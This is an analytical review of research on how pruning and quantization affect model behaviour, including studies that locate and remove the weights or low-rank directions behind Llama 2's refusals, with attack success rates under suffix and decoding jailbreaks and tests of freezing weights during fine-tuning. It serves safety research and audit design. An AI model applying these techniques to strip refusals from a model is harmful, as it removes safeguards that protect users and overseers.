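In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used magnitude pruning, removing weights gradually during training so the remaining weights could adjust. They applied quantization after training. They trained 30 networks for each setting, because networks that start from different random weights already disagree about some images. At 90% sparsity, average accuracy fell only from 76.68% to 72.60%. Yet accuracy on 637 of the 1,000 classes changed significantly relative to that average, compared with 119 classes under fixed-point 8-bit quantization.

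To test a class, Hooker and colleagues subtract each network's overall accuracy from its accuracy on the class, which gives a difference $d$. The 30 intact and 30 compressed networks provide two sets of differences. Welch's t-test compares their means $\bar d$, taking account of their variances $s^2$:

$$t = \frac{\bar d_{\text{compressed}}-\bar d_{\text{intact}}}{\sqrt{s^2_{\text{compressed}}/30+s^2_{\text{intact}}/30}}$$

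A class counts as changed if a gap this large would arise by chance at most 5% of the time. A class that loses four points when the whole network loses four keeps the same $d$, so it doesn't count. A class whose accuracy drops from 80% to 66% goes from about 3 points above the average to almost 7 below, so it probably counts. Some of the 637 classes gained relative to the average, but the typical loss was much larger than the typical gain.

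The second measure compares the networks' predictions on single images. For each image, Hooker and colleagues find the most common prediction among the 30 intact networks and the most common among the 30 pruned ones. If the two differ, they call the image a pruning identified exemplar, or PIE. The definition doesn't use the correct label, so a PIE can be an image that the pruned networks get right and the intact ones get wrong.

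| Setting | Accuracy | Changed classes | PIEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% sparsity | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% sparsity | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% sparsity | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% sparsity | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit rounding | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit, dynamic range | 76.10% | 144 | 2,193 |
| 8-bit, fixed-point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

Part of each count is noise. With 1,000 tests at a 5% threshold, about 50 classes would count as changed even if compression had no effect. Rounding to 16 bits hardly alters a network, yet it produced 58 changed classes and 2,019 PIEs. The figures at 30% sparsity are close to what chance would produce, while those at 70% and 90% are far above it.

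Hooker and colleagues conclude that quantization does less uneven damage than pruning, but they compare 8-bit quantization with 90% sparsity, which reduces accuracy much more. Fixed-point quantization and 30% sparsity both left accuracy at 76.46%, but quantization changed 119 classes and pruning changed 68. So the results don't establish that quantization does less uneven damage when both methods reduce accuracy equally.

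PIEs are hard even for an intact network, which classified 76.75% of the whole test set correctly but only 39.81% of a sample of PIEs. To find out why, Hooker and colleagues had 85 people describe 1,230 images without knowing which were PIEs. Participants judged that 43.55% of the PIEs required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 8.9% of the other images. They found several objects in 59.15% of PIEs and 39.53% of the other images, and a wrong or inadequate label in 20.05% of PIEs and 8.90% of the others. Blurred or otherwise corrupted images were about equally common in both groups. Many PIEs therefore have more than one defensible answer, and pruning changed which one the network gave.

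### Under-represented groups

If pruning mostly affects unusual inputs, it may harm groups of people who are rare in the training data. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, using a network trained to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. Blond women made up 14% of the training images and blond men 0.85%. At 95% sparsity, overall accuracy fell from 94.73% to 93.39%. The rate at which the network wrongly called people blond rose by 49.54% for men and 6.32% for women.

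These percentages exaggerate the difference, because the false positive rates before pruning were only 0.93% for men and 4.12% for women. The increases were about 0.5 and 0.3 percentage points. A false positive for a man means labeling a man blond when he isn't, so the scarcity of blond men doesn't obviously explain the increase. The network's rate of missing blond hair rose by 8% for men and 40% for women, though it had already been missing 63% of blond men. Total errors rose by nearly the same proportion for both sexes. The age results are clearer. Errors rose by 36% for older people and 21% for young people, and by 49% for older men but only 8% for young men.

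In *Prune Responsibly*, Paganini (2020) looked for the same pattern across 120,906 image classifiers, covering four architectures, eight datasets and several pruning methods. She fitted a regression that predicts a class's accuracy after pruning from its accuracy before pruning, the model's sparsity, the class's share of the training data and its visual complexity, measured by the variety of pixel values. With the other factors held constant, accuracy after pruning was lower for classes with fewer examples and for more complex classes. The two effects are separate, so a common class can also be vulnerable to pruning if its images are complex.

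Group averages can also hide damage to individuals. In one of Paganini's case studies, a network learned to read handwritten digits from known writers, some of them high-school students and others government employees. She pruned it to 98.6% sparsity, and average accuracy fell from about 97% to 78%. Accuracy fell at similar rates across the groups, but for one writer it fell from 100% to 47.7%. It tended to fall more for writers whose digits were more tilted.

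### Why a small group can lose more

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, explain the pattern with the same Taylor expansion that underlies pruning scores, applied to each group separately. Let $R(a)$ be the increase in loss on group $a$ after pruning, and $\delta$ the change in the weights. Then

$$R(a)\;\le\;\lVert g_a\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert+\tfrac12\,\lambda(H_a)\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2+O(\lVert\delta\rVert^3)$$

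where $g_a$ is the gradient of the loss on that group's data, $H_a$ is the Hessian on the same data, and $\lambda(H_a)$ is its largest eigenvalue, the curvature in the steepest direction. All groups share one network, so $\delta$ is the same for everyone. Any difference between the groups' bounds must come from their gradients and curvatures.

Small groups tend to have large gradients because of how training ends. Training stops near a minimum of the average loss, where the total gradient is zero. With two groups that make up shares $p_a$ and $p_b$ of the data, this means

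$$p_a g_a+p_b g_b=0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lVert g_b\rVert=\frac{p_a}{p_b}\,\lVert g_a\rVert$$

If group $a$ supplies 90% of the examples and group $b$ 10%, $b$'s gradient is nine times as large as $a$'s and points the opposite way. Suppose the gradient norms are 0.1 for $a$ and 0.9 for $b$, and pruning shifts the weights by 0.5 in the direction that most increases $b$'s loss. To first order, $b$'s loss rises by 0.45 and $a$'s falls by 0.05. The average change is $0.1\times0.45-0.9\times0.05=0$, so a developer who checks only the average would miss the harm to $b$.

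The curvature term adds a second reason. For a two-class classifier that gives one class probability $f$, Tran and colleagues show that the bound on curvature grows with $f(1-f)$. This product is 0.25 when the network is undecided at $f=0.5$ and about 0.01 at $f=0.99$. A group whose members lie near the decision boundary, where the predicted class switches, is therefore more vulnerable to any change in the weights.

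These are upper bounds, so a group with a high bound need not lose much accuracy, since pruning might shift the weights in a direction that helps it. In the experiments, though, the losses mostly followed the theory. Tran and colleagues pruned a network that classified faces by ethnicity. Accuracy held steady or improved for the largest group, with 42% of the images, but dropped sharply for a group with 7%. That group had both large gradients and high curvature, so we can't tell from this experiment which mattered more.

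Tran and colleagues also retrained networks under a constraint that pushes every group's loss towards the overall loss. In one test, retraining this way after pruning to 90% sparsity cut the accuracy gap between the best and worst age groups from 13.4 to 5 points, but overall accuracy fell from 55.9% to 47.2%.

### From rare classes to refusals

Pruning may damage refusals in the same way. Wanda's calibration data are usually passages of web text, which rarely contain refusals of harmful requests. A weight that matters mainly for refusals may therefore get a low score and be deleted.

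However, a behavior that is rare in calibration data can be common in training data. Tran and colleagues' small groups have large gradients because larger groups dominated training, but alignment training includes many refusals. Once a model is almost certain to refuse an obviously criminal request, the gradient and curvature on that refusal are small, so the bound predicts little damage from a small change in the weights. This suggests the opposite effect from the rarity of refusals in calibration data, and neither consideration is enough to determine how much refusal a given model will lose.

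The pruning procedures also differ. Hooker's and Paganini's networks kept training while they were pruned, which gave them a chance to recover. Language models pruned with Wanda usually aren't retrained, so damage to refusal could be worse than we would expect from the classifier results, or affect different inputs.

The first study of PIEs in text further weakens the link with rarity. In *As easy as PIE*, Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) pruned two kinds of text classifier, BERT (a transformer) and an older kind of network, with 30 training runs per setting. PIEs appeared in both common and rare classes, roughly in proportion to class size except in the most frequent classes. They were slightly longer and harder to read than other texts, by at most 6% on any measure, and many had a large influence on training. Tropeano and colleagues didn't test models that generate text, such as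 chatbots.

In chatbots, closeness to the decision boundary probably predicts what pruning changes better than rarity does. Pruning should change a model's responses to requests it only just refuses, because they are ambiguous or disguised by a jailbreak, before it changes responses to blatantly harmful ones. The direction of the change is uncertain. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that 4-bit rounding made one small chat model more compliant in one test and another model less compliant in a different test.

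### Disagreement as an audit list

The inputs on which the full and compressed models disagree can also serve as a short list for people to check, as Hooker and colleagues proposed in their 2020 paper. Compiling the list requires neither the correct answers nor labels for age or sex, which are expensive and raise privacy concerns. To rank the images, the researchers count how many networks in each population choose each class and add up the absolute differences between the two populations. If 28 of 30 intact networks label a person blond and only 10 of 30 pruned ones do, the score is $|28-10|+|2-20|=36$.

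Few researchers can train 30 copies of a large language model, so later studies compare one model with its compressed version. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) counted "flips", answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Across six quantization methods and seven sets of questions, accuracy changed by at most 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. With Wanda pruning, flips rose steadily with sparsity while accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, barely changed.

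Dutta and colleagues explain why the gains and losses nearly cancel by the margin, the gap in probability between a model's best and second-best options. On MMLU, the average margin of the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model was 0.758 for right answers and 0.434 for wrong ones. One form of 4-bit quantization changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. The model had fewer wrong answers than right ones, but the wrong ones changed more easily, and some became correct. Dutta and colleagues regard flips only as a warning, because a changed answer may not make the model worse in use.

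The same cancellation appears in reward models, which score responses during alignment training. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, asked reward models to choose the better of two responses in 2,985 pairs. Quantizing one of them to 4 bits made 60 decisions worse and 59 better, leaving accuracy almost exactly where it was. If quantization adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the difference $m$ between two scores, the chance that the choice flips is

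$$P(\text{flip})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. That gives about 16% when the difference equals $\sigma$ and 2% when it is twice as large. The formula overestimated the overall flip rate in all 30 settings that Shewale and colleagues tested with such models, but at least 89% of flips did fall within $2\sigma$.

Since low margins predict flips, an auditor can choose test inputs before compressing the model. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) took the 200 images about which each intact classifier was least certain and ran them through converted versions of that classifier, many of them quantized. All 40 conversions that changed at least 0.5% of decisions on the full test set also changed the decision on at least one of these 200 images. Random sets of 200 images revealed changes in 95% of these conversions. For refusal,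 the corresponding list would contain requests that the full model narrowly refuses or accepts.

A person has to read the disagreements, or at least sort them by type, because their number doesn't show what kind they are. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Almeida Felicio (2026) examined 802 altered copies of 19 models. Pruning and quantization changed similar numbers of next-token choices when they moved the model's probabilities equally far, but she cautions that the changes may differ in how much harm they do.

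For safety, the important type is a refusal that turns into compliance. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), which concerns quantization of the stored intermediate results that a model reuses while writing, defines a measure for it:

$$\text{ConditionalFlip}=\frac{\text{requests refused before compression but answered after it}}{\text{requests refused before compression}}$$

Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests. After compression, it answers 8 of those 80 and refuses 8 that it used to answer. The refusal rate is still 80%, but ConditionalFlip is 10% (8 of 80). The 8 new answers are the ones to read first.

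Some decisions change without any meaningful damage to the model. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) changed the serving software, restarted servers and altered how many requests ran together, while keeping the precision of the weights fixed. Each of these steps, and restarting already quantized models, changed between 0 and 0.92% of 2,400 decisions, whereas 4-bit quantization changed 3.5 to 5.8%. Free-form replies are less stable. In one of Kaya's tests, 8-bit quantization changed the safety label on 3.0% to 10.1% of harmful requests with no significant shift in the overall rate. One refusal lost at 4 bits is therefore weak evidence of damage, and an auditor needs to run an 8-bit copy on the same requests to see how many labels change anyway.

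## Locating the weights behind refusal in Llama 2

Wei and colleagues wanted to know how few weights they could remove to stop a chatbot from refusing while leaving its other abilities mostly intact. A small number would help explain why safety training is so easy to undo. They studied the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion weights, which Meta had trained extensively for safety and whose weights are public. Few other models met both conditions at the time, so the results cover a single model family.

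### Data and tests

The harmful requests came from AdvBench, a benchmark of 520 instructions. Wei and colleagues used 420 of them for scoring and kept 100 for testing. They sent the 420 requests to the 7B model and collected its refusals, which gave 7,220 request-response pairs. One version of this dataset contains the full responses, and another only the opening judgement, such as "I am sorry". The utility data came from Alpaca-Cleaned, a set of everyday instructions with answers. They filtered out safety-related examples, which left 45,874 pairs. They computed each set of scores from a sample of 128 pairs.

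The pruning scores covered all seven weight matrices in every layer, four in the attention block and three in the feed-forward block. Utility was the average accuracy on six sets of questions that test reading, logical inference, common sense and school science. The intact 7B model scored 0.58, while guessing would score about 0.375, because three of the sets offer two possible answers and the others usually offer four.

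Wei and colleagues measured the attack success rate on the 100 test requests under three conditions. In ordinary use, the model received its system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation). The suffix attack dropped the system prompt and added a string of characters optimised by an algorithm to defeat refusals. The decoding attack dropped both the system prompt and the markers that normally set off the user's message, and it counted as successful if any of five randomly sampled responses was successful. They used the phrase-matching judge for all three conditions.

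### Removing weights with and without the set difference

Removing the weights that either SNIP or Wanda scored highest on refusals ended refusals in the 7B model, but also cut accuracy to about 0.35, no better than guessing. A model in that state can hardly write a grammatical sentence, so many of the apparent successes may be gibberish. The experiment shows that refusals depend on weights the model needs for all its writing, but it doesn't identify any that are specific to refusal.

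The set difference, which leaves out weights that also score high on utility data, gave a much clearer result. Wei and colleagues used it only with SNIP, which had done slightly better than Wanda in early trials. These are some of the pruned models they report:

| Model | Weights removed | Ordinary use | Suffix attack | Decoding attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.86% | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
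| 7B | 2.10% | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| 7B | 2.75% | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| 13B | 0.53% | 0.13 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 13B | 1.46% | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| 13B | 2.15% | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.53 |

With less than 1% of their weights removed, both models still refused most plain requests but complied under nearly all attacks. The removed weights seem to have provided a margin of safety that plain requests don't test. The evidence is stronger for the 13B model because the intact version resisted every suffix. The intact 7B model already failed against some suffixes, so pruning accounts for only part of its 0.97 attack success rate.

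Accuracy stayed above 0.5 in all these models, but the 7B model's fall from 0.58 to 0.51 removed about a third of its advantage over guessing. The 7B model's scored matrices hold about 6.5 billion weights, so even a "sparse" 3% of them is nearly 200 million.

Wei and colleagues chose the two thresholds by grid search and reported the best combinations. They used the same 100 test requests for both steps, so the figures are somewhat optimistic. Several combinations worked about equally well, so the method doesn't identify a unique set of refusal weights. The test requests and the scoring requests both came from AdvBench, so it is unclear how much the chosen weights depend on that benchmark's style of request.

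Scoring the weights on only the opening judgements gave very similar results to scoring them on the full refusals. The weights that matter for starting a refusal are apparently enough to explain the effect.

### Directions instead of single weights

Wei and colleagues' other method, ActSVD, looks for patterns spread over a whole matrix. It finds the main directions in the outputs $WX$ with a singular value decomposition, which orders them by how much of the total squared output each one accounts for. Keeping the top $r$ directions gives

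$$WX\approx USV^\top,\qquad \widehat W=UU^\top W$$

where the columns of $U$ are those directions. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take, and $\widehat W$ has rank at most $r$. It is also the best possible choice. According to a standard theorem (Eckart–Young–Mirsky), the closest rank-$r$ approximation to $WX$ in squared error is $UU^\top WX$, and $\widehat W$ produces exactly that.

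Like the top-scoring weights, the leading safety directions support the model's general abilities. Removing one of the 4,096 directions from each matrix of the 7B model cut the model's accuracy to 0.38. Wei and colleagues therefore subtracted only the part of the safety directions that lies outside the leading utility directions.

For example, suppose a matrix has two outputs, the main utility direction is $(1, 0)$, and the main safety direction is $(0.8, 0.6)$. A typical refusal output of $(0.8, 0.6)$ lies entirely along the safety direction, so it loses its whole second coordinate and becomes $(0.8, 0)$. An ordinary output of $(1, 0)$ partly overlaps the safety direction. Its projection onto that direction is $(0.64, 0.48)$, and subtracting the second coordinate of the projection leaves $(1, -0.48)$. Both outputs keep their utility coordinate, but the ordinary output now has an error in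 its second coordinate, so the method limits the damage to utility without fully preventing it.

In the 7B model, a change of rank 6 to each matrix raised the attack success rate in ordinary use from 0 to 0.71 and left accuracy at its original level. Such a change alters nearly every weight, but for a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights it can be specified with about 49,000 numbers, 0.3% as many as the matrix contains. The 13B model was more resistant. Four of the five best settings reached attack success rates of only 0.30 to 0.41 in ordinary use, with accuracy around 0.61. The fifth reached 0.91, but accuracy fell to 0.52.

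In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) doubt that directions of this kind are specific to safety. They took the directions in which alignment training had changed the weights of five Llama and Qwen models most. They then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on a small dataset of either mathematics problems or harmful answers. Keeping only the part of the fine-tuning weight change that lay along the alignment directions preserved more of its effect than keeping an equally large part along random directions, for both mathematical ability and harmfulness.

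In another test, Ponkshe and colleagues mixed 20% harmful answers into the mathematics data and removed the part of the change that lay along the alignment directions. Mathematical ability fell faster than when they removed random parts, but harmfulness fell at about the same rate. Any training therefore seems to have a large effect along the alignment directions.

This agrees with the drop to 0.38 when Wei and colleagues removed the leading safety direction. It doesn't directly contradict Wei and colleagues' projection result, because Ponkshe and colleagues found directions in weight changes and didn't subtract the ones that matter for utility.

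### Where safety and utility overlap

When both lists contain the top 5% of weights in the 7B model, the set difference contains 2.41% of all weights, so the other 2.59% are on both lists. More than half of the weights with the highest refusal scores are thus also among the most important for everyday instructions. Two random lists of that length would share only 0.25% of all weights.

Wei and colleagues measured this overlap in each matrix with intersection over union (IoU), also called the Jaccard index. It divides the number of weights on both lists by the number on at least one of them:

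$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

For the whole 7B model, the figures above give an IoU of 2.59/7.41, or about 0.35, compared with 0.026 for random lists. The IoU was lower in feed-forward matrices than in attention matrices, so Wei and colleagues conclude that feed-forward blocks separate the two behaviours better.

They found the same pattern in the directions from ActSVD. For the top 100 utility directions $U^u$ and the top 100 safety directions $U^s$, they computed

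$$\phi=\frac{\lVert (U^u)^\top U^s\rVert_F^2}{100}$$

The numerator adds up the squared overlaps between every utility direction and every safety direction. The result is 0 if the two sets are perpendicular and 1 if they span the same space. Two random sets of 100 directions out of 4,096 would give about 0.024. The overlap was again lower in the feed-forward blocks.

### Probes compared with pruning scores

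Wei and colleagues trained probes on the model's attention heads using 420 harmful and 420 harmless instructions. Probes on more than half of the 7B model's 1,024 heads distinguished the two with over 95% accuracy, and even the worst probe reached 78%. The heads with the most accurate probes were mostly in the middle layers. But removing those heads consistently led to a lower attack success rate than removing the weights chosen by set difference, at the same level of utility.

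One reason is that nearly every head carries the information, so probe accuracy hardly distinguishes between them. Each probe's accuracy was measured on 240 instructions, so the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points when accuracy is near 95%. The order of the top few hundred heads is therefore largely noise. The harmless instructions also came from a different dataset, so a probe could succeed by recognising that dataset's topics or style.

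The two methods also removed different things, so the comparison doesn't show that pruning scores are better than probes in general. The probes selected whole attention heads, each with about 2 million weights in the 7B model, while the set difference selected individual weights. The set difference could also include weights from the feed-forward blocks, where safety and utility overlap less, while the probes covered only attention.

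### Removing the weights least relevant to safety

Wei and colleagues also did the opposite, removing the weights that scored lowest on refusals. Removing 10% of the weights at random lowered the 7B model's accuracy below 0.5 and weakened its refusals. When they removed the lowest-scoring weights instead, accuracy held up even with a much larger share removed, and the model became slightly more resistant to both kinds of attack. They suggest that some of these weights make the model less safe.

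Removing the weights with the lowest SNIP scores made the 13B model slightly more resistant to decoding attacks, but removing those with the lowest Wanda scores made it less resistant. The suffix results are hard to interpret for both models because the researchers had prepared the suffixes in advance. A suffix may fail on a pruned model simply because it was optimised for a different network.

The improvement may also come from the pruned model refusing more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones, because scores computed on refusals preserve the weights a model uses to refuse. The accuracy tests wouldn't detect this, since they compare the probabilities of fixed answers without requiring a written reply.

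### Freezing weights during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the new data are harmless. If refusals depend on a small set of weights, a developer might protect them by freezing those weights while the rest of the model trains. Wei and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the 7B model on 10, 50 or 100 examples from Alpaca. They froze the weights with the highest safety scores, including those that also mattered for utility, and measured the attack success rate in ordinary use.

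| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 9.6% | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 28.8% | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 48.1% | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 67.3% | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Freezing helped noticeably only with 10 fine-tuning examples. With 100 examples, freezing two-thirds of the model lowered the rate from 0.94 to 0.89, a difference of five requests in 100 that could easily be due to chance. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original mechanism. The weights they flagged may be necessary for refusal in the original model, but keeping them unchanged was not enough to preserve it. Later work, such as *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026), still cites this result as a limit on freezing.

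### A more favourable test of freezing

Li and Kim (2024) report in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, published at ICLR 2026, that freezing does help. They hypothesize that a model capable of carrying out harmful requests learns only two things from safety training: whether to fulfil or refuse a request, and a few standard ways of refusing. If this is a simple yes-or-no classification, a small part of the network should be enough for it.

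As indirect evidence, Li and Kim compared a model's activations after a harmful request alone with those after the same request plus the start of either a refusal or a compliant answer. The activations for the request alone were closer to those with the refusal in safety-trained models, but closer to those with the compliant answer in models trained only to follow instructions. Li and Kim accept that their hypothesis requires this result but that the result isn't enough to prove it.

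To find the important parts, they scored whole units, meaning feed-forward neurons and the corresponding channels in attention blocks. If $x_{nj}$ is the activation of unit $j$ on example $n$, $\bar x_j$ its average, and $W_{:,j}$ the column of weights that multiplies it, the score is

$$I_j=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(x_{nj}-\bar x_j)^2\,\lVert W_{:,j}\rVert_2^2$$

A unit scores high if its activation varies a lot between examples and its outgoing weights are large. Like Wanda, the score does not account for what later layers do with the output. Li and Kim standardised the scores within each layer, subtracted each unit's utility score from its safety score, and ranked the units across the whole model by the difference.

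In the 7B Llama 2 chat model, 1.3% of units were classed as safety-critical and about 71% as "complex", meaning that they support both safety and utility. Removing the safety-critical units raised the attack success rate from 18% to 84% without a system prompt, but only from 3% to 19% with one. Average accuracy fell from 58.3% to 56.9%. After fine-tuning on Dolly, a set of everyday instructions, more than half of the safety-critical units had become complex.

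In the freezing test, Li and Kim froze the safety-critical units and the highest-ranked complex ones, about 7% of the Llama 2 model in total, and fine-tuned the rest on all 52,000 Alpaca examples or on Dolly. They trained the partly frozen models for twice as many epochs (passes through the data) as the ordinarily fine-tuned ones, so that both would learn the new task equally well. Utility was about the same with and without freezing.

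The table below compares their results with those of Wei and colleagues. The last column gives the share of the increase in attack success that freezing prevented. The other figures are attack success rates on AdvBench, from judges that look for refusal phrases. In the Wei rows, 67% of the weights were frozen.

| Study | Model and fine-tuning data | Before | Nothing frozen | Frozen | Increase prevented |
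|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei | Llama 2 7B, 10 Alpaca examples | 0% | 53% | 23% | 57% |
| Wei | Llama 2 7B, 100 Alpaca examples | 0% | 94% | 89% | 5% |
| Li and Kim | Llama 2 7B, all of Alpaca | 0.2% | 5.3% | 3.0% | 46% |
| Li and Kim | Llama 2 7B, Dolly | 0.2% | 11.9% | 3.7% | 71% |
| Li and Kim | Llama 3 8B, Dolly | 1.5% | 61.2% | 51.4% | 16% |
| Li and Kim | Mistral 7B, all of Alpaca | 15.2% | 89.6% | 74.0% | 21% |

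The studies differ most in the column with nothing frozen. Wei and colleagues' fine-tuning destroyed nearly all refusals, while Li and Kim's barely affected the same Llama 2 model. Li and Kim call their method robust because it withstands fine-tuning on the whole Alpaca dataset, when earlier methods failed after 50 examples, but their Llama 2 model kept most of its refusals without any freezing. Where their fine-tuning did serious damage, as with Llama 3 and Mistral, freezing prevented only a small part of it.

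The number of examples is a poor guide to how severe a fine-tuning test is. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on random Alpaca examples and measured harmful responses on HEx-PHI, another set of harmful requests. The attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4% after 100 examples and was 71.2% after 5,000. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, may matter more. *DataRx* (2026) suggests that earlier studies with low learning rates and strongly aligned models may have underestimated how much fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety.

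The studies also differ in what they froze. Wei and colleagues ranked individual weights by SNIP score within each row, while Li and Kim ranked whole units across the model and took utility into account. Li and Kim conclude that the basic unit of safety is the neuron, but the studies differ in so many ways that freezing may have worked for reasons other than the size of the unit. A fairer test would freeze both selections under the same fine-tuning procedure.

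Li and Kim compared their selection with "safety neurons" chosen by an earlier method, freezing a similar share of the model in both cases. After Alpaca fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 3.0% with their units frozen and 4.4% with the safety neurons frozen. Their starting rate of 0.19% corresponds to one request in 520, so the test apparently covered all of AdvBench, including the 420 requests they had used for scoring. If so, the two selections differ by only about eight requests. Freezing also helped on HEx-PHI, which they had not used for scoring. A safety classifier judged 18.4% of responses harmful after ordinary fine-tuning and 12.1% after fine-tuning with frozen units.

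Li and Kim also compared LoRA with full fine-tuning to try to show that freezing doesn't work merely by restricting training. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, yet the model lost more refusals with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues found the reverse in a test with 100 examples, where the attack success rate was 2.4% with LoRA and 75.4% with full fine-tuning. The benefit of restricting training evidently depends on the procedure.

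Guo and colleagues' other results suggest why freezing can fail even if it protects the right weights. They converted the activations at each layer into next-token predictions and compared the scores of refusal words with those of compliant words. After fine-tuning, the scores of refusal words still rose through the later layers, but those of compliant words started rising earlier and rose higher. Ten examples of refusals were enough to bring the attack success rate back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, which would be surprising if the model had lost the ability to recognise harmful requests. A frozen weight's effect can also change, because its inputs change as earlier layers train, and later layers can learn to favour compliance whatever the weight contributes.

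## Whether different data and methods flag the same weights

Wei and colleagues scored Llama 2's weights and tested the model on requests from one benchmark, AdvBench. If refusal depends on a fixed set of weights, scores computed on other harmful requests should pick out roughly the same weights. If they don't, a developer who freezes or monitors the chosen weights may be protecting something specific to one collection of prompts. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested this by running four published localization methods on different safety datasets, with ten datasets for most of the methods.

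### Three criteria for a safety region

Li and colleagues use "safety region" for a part of the model that controls its safety behaviour, and they propose three criteria for one:

- Reliability: changing the region changes how the model responds to harmful requests.
- Locality: changing the region leaves the model's other abilities intact.
- Convergent identifiability: different safety datasets lead to the same region, even if they cover different kinds of harm.

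Earlier studies had partly tested the first two, usually by deleting the chosen weights and measuring refusals and utility. Li and colleagues tested the third.

For SNIP and Wanda, their first dataset paired AdvBench requests with short refusals, as in Wei and colleagues' study. They drew the other nine from PKU-SafeRLHF-QA, a large collection of questions and answers, using only the most severe harms and mixing several categories in each dataset. Every dataset had 128 examples. They then extended the IoU from two sets of top-scoring weights to all ten:

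$$\mathrm{IoU}(S_0,\dots,S_9)=\frac{|S_0\cap S_1\cap\dots\cap S_9|}{|S_0\cup S_1\cup\dots\cup S_9|}$$

If the region were fixed, the sets would be identical and their intersection over union (IoU) would be 1. On the 7B Llama 2 chat model, the SNIP sets had an IoU of 0.29 when each contained the top 1% of weights in every matrix, and 0.42 when each contained the top 9%. The Wanda sets had an IoU of 0.57 at 1% and 0.72 at 9%.

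Li and colleagues next removed the weights that also scored high on harmless instructions, as in Wei and colleagues' set difference. The overlap fell to 0.17–0.24 for SNIP and 0.27–0.35 for Wanda. The table gives the IoU before and after this step for the three methods that select weights or neurons and for NLSR, which works on LoRA weights. The ranges cover different thresholds.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
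|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 0.29–0.42, then 0.17–0.24 | 0.30–0.42, then 0.20–0.26 | 0.35–0.46, then 0.21–0.26 |
| Wanda | 0.57–0.72, then 0.27–0.35 | 0.56–0.69, then 0.28–0.37 | 0.57–0.69, then 0.26–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | 0.62, then 0.16 | 0.57, then 0.17 | 0.48, then 0.14 |
| NLSR | – | 0.01, then 0.001 | 0.45, then 0.09 |

### Comparison with chance

If two random sets each contain a fraction $q$ of the weights, their expected IoU is about

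$$\frac{q^2}{2q-q^2}=\frac{q}{2-q}$$

or 0.005 for sets of 1%. For ten random sets it is about $q^{10}/(1-(1-q)^{10})$, which for sets of 1% is around $10^{-19}$. Even if each set contained 9% of the 6.5 billion scored weights in Llama 2 7B, ten random sets would share less than one weight on average. The ten SNIP sets of that size share at least 260 million. The datasets clearly have a lot in common, although the overlap is also far from the 1 that a fixed region would produce.

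A ten-way IoU can be low even when any two of the sets are similar. Suppose ten sets contain 100 weights each, with 80 common to all ten and 20 that appear in no other set. The union contains 80 + 200 = 280 weights, so the ten-way IoU is 80/280, or 0.29, while any two of the sets have an IoU of 80/120, or 0.67. If ten sets of equal size have an IoU of 0.29, the weights common to all of them make up between 31% and 80% of each set. Li and colleagues describe their results as "low to moderate overlap", which is therefore compatible with a substantial common core.

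However, the model seems to need much of that core for ordinary text. If 50 of the 80 shared weights in the example also score high on utility and none of the others do, removing those 50 lowers the IoU to 30/230, or 0.13. The IoU falls when utility weights are more common in the core than in the rest of the sets. Li and colleagues found that it fell with every method for which they could compute an overlap, so the weights specific to safety vary more between datasets than the full sets do.

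Some of the variation is probably noise, because the nine PKU-SafeRLHF datasets select different weights even though they cover almost identical mixtures of topics. A hard cutoff adds to the variation, since a small change in score can move a weight into or out of the top 1%. Larger samples might therefore increase the overlap.

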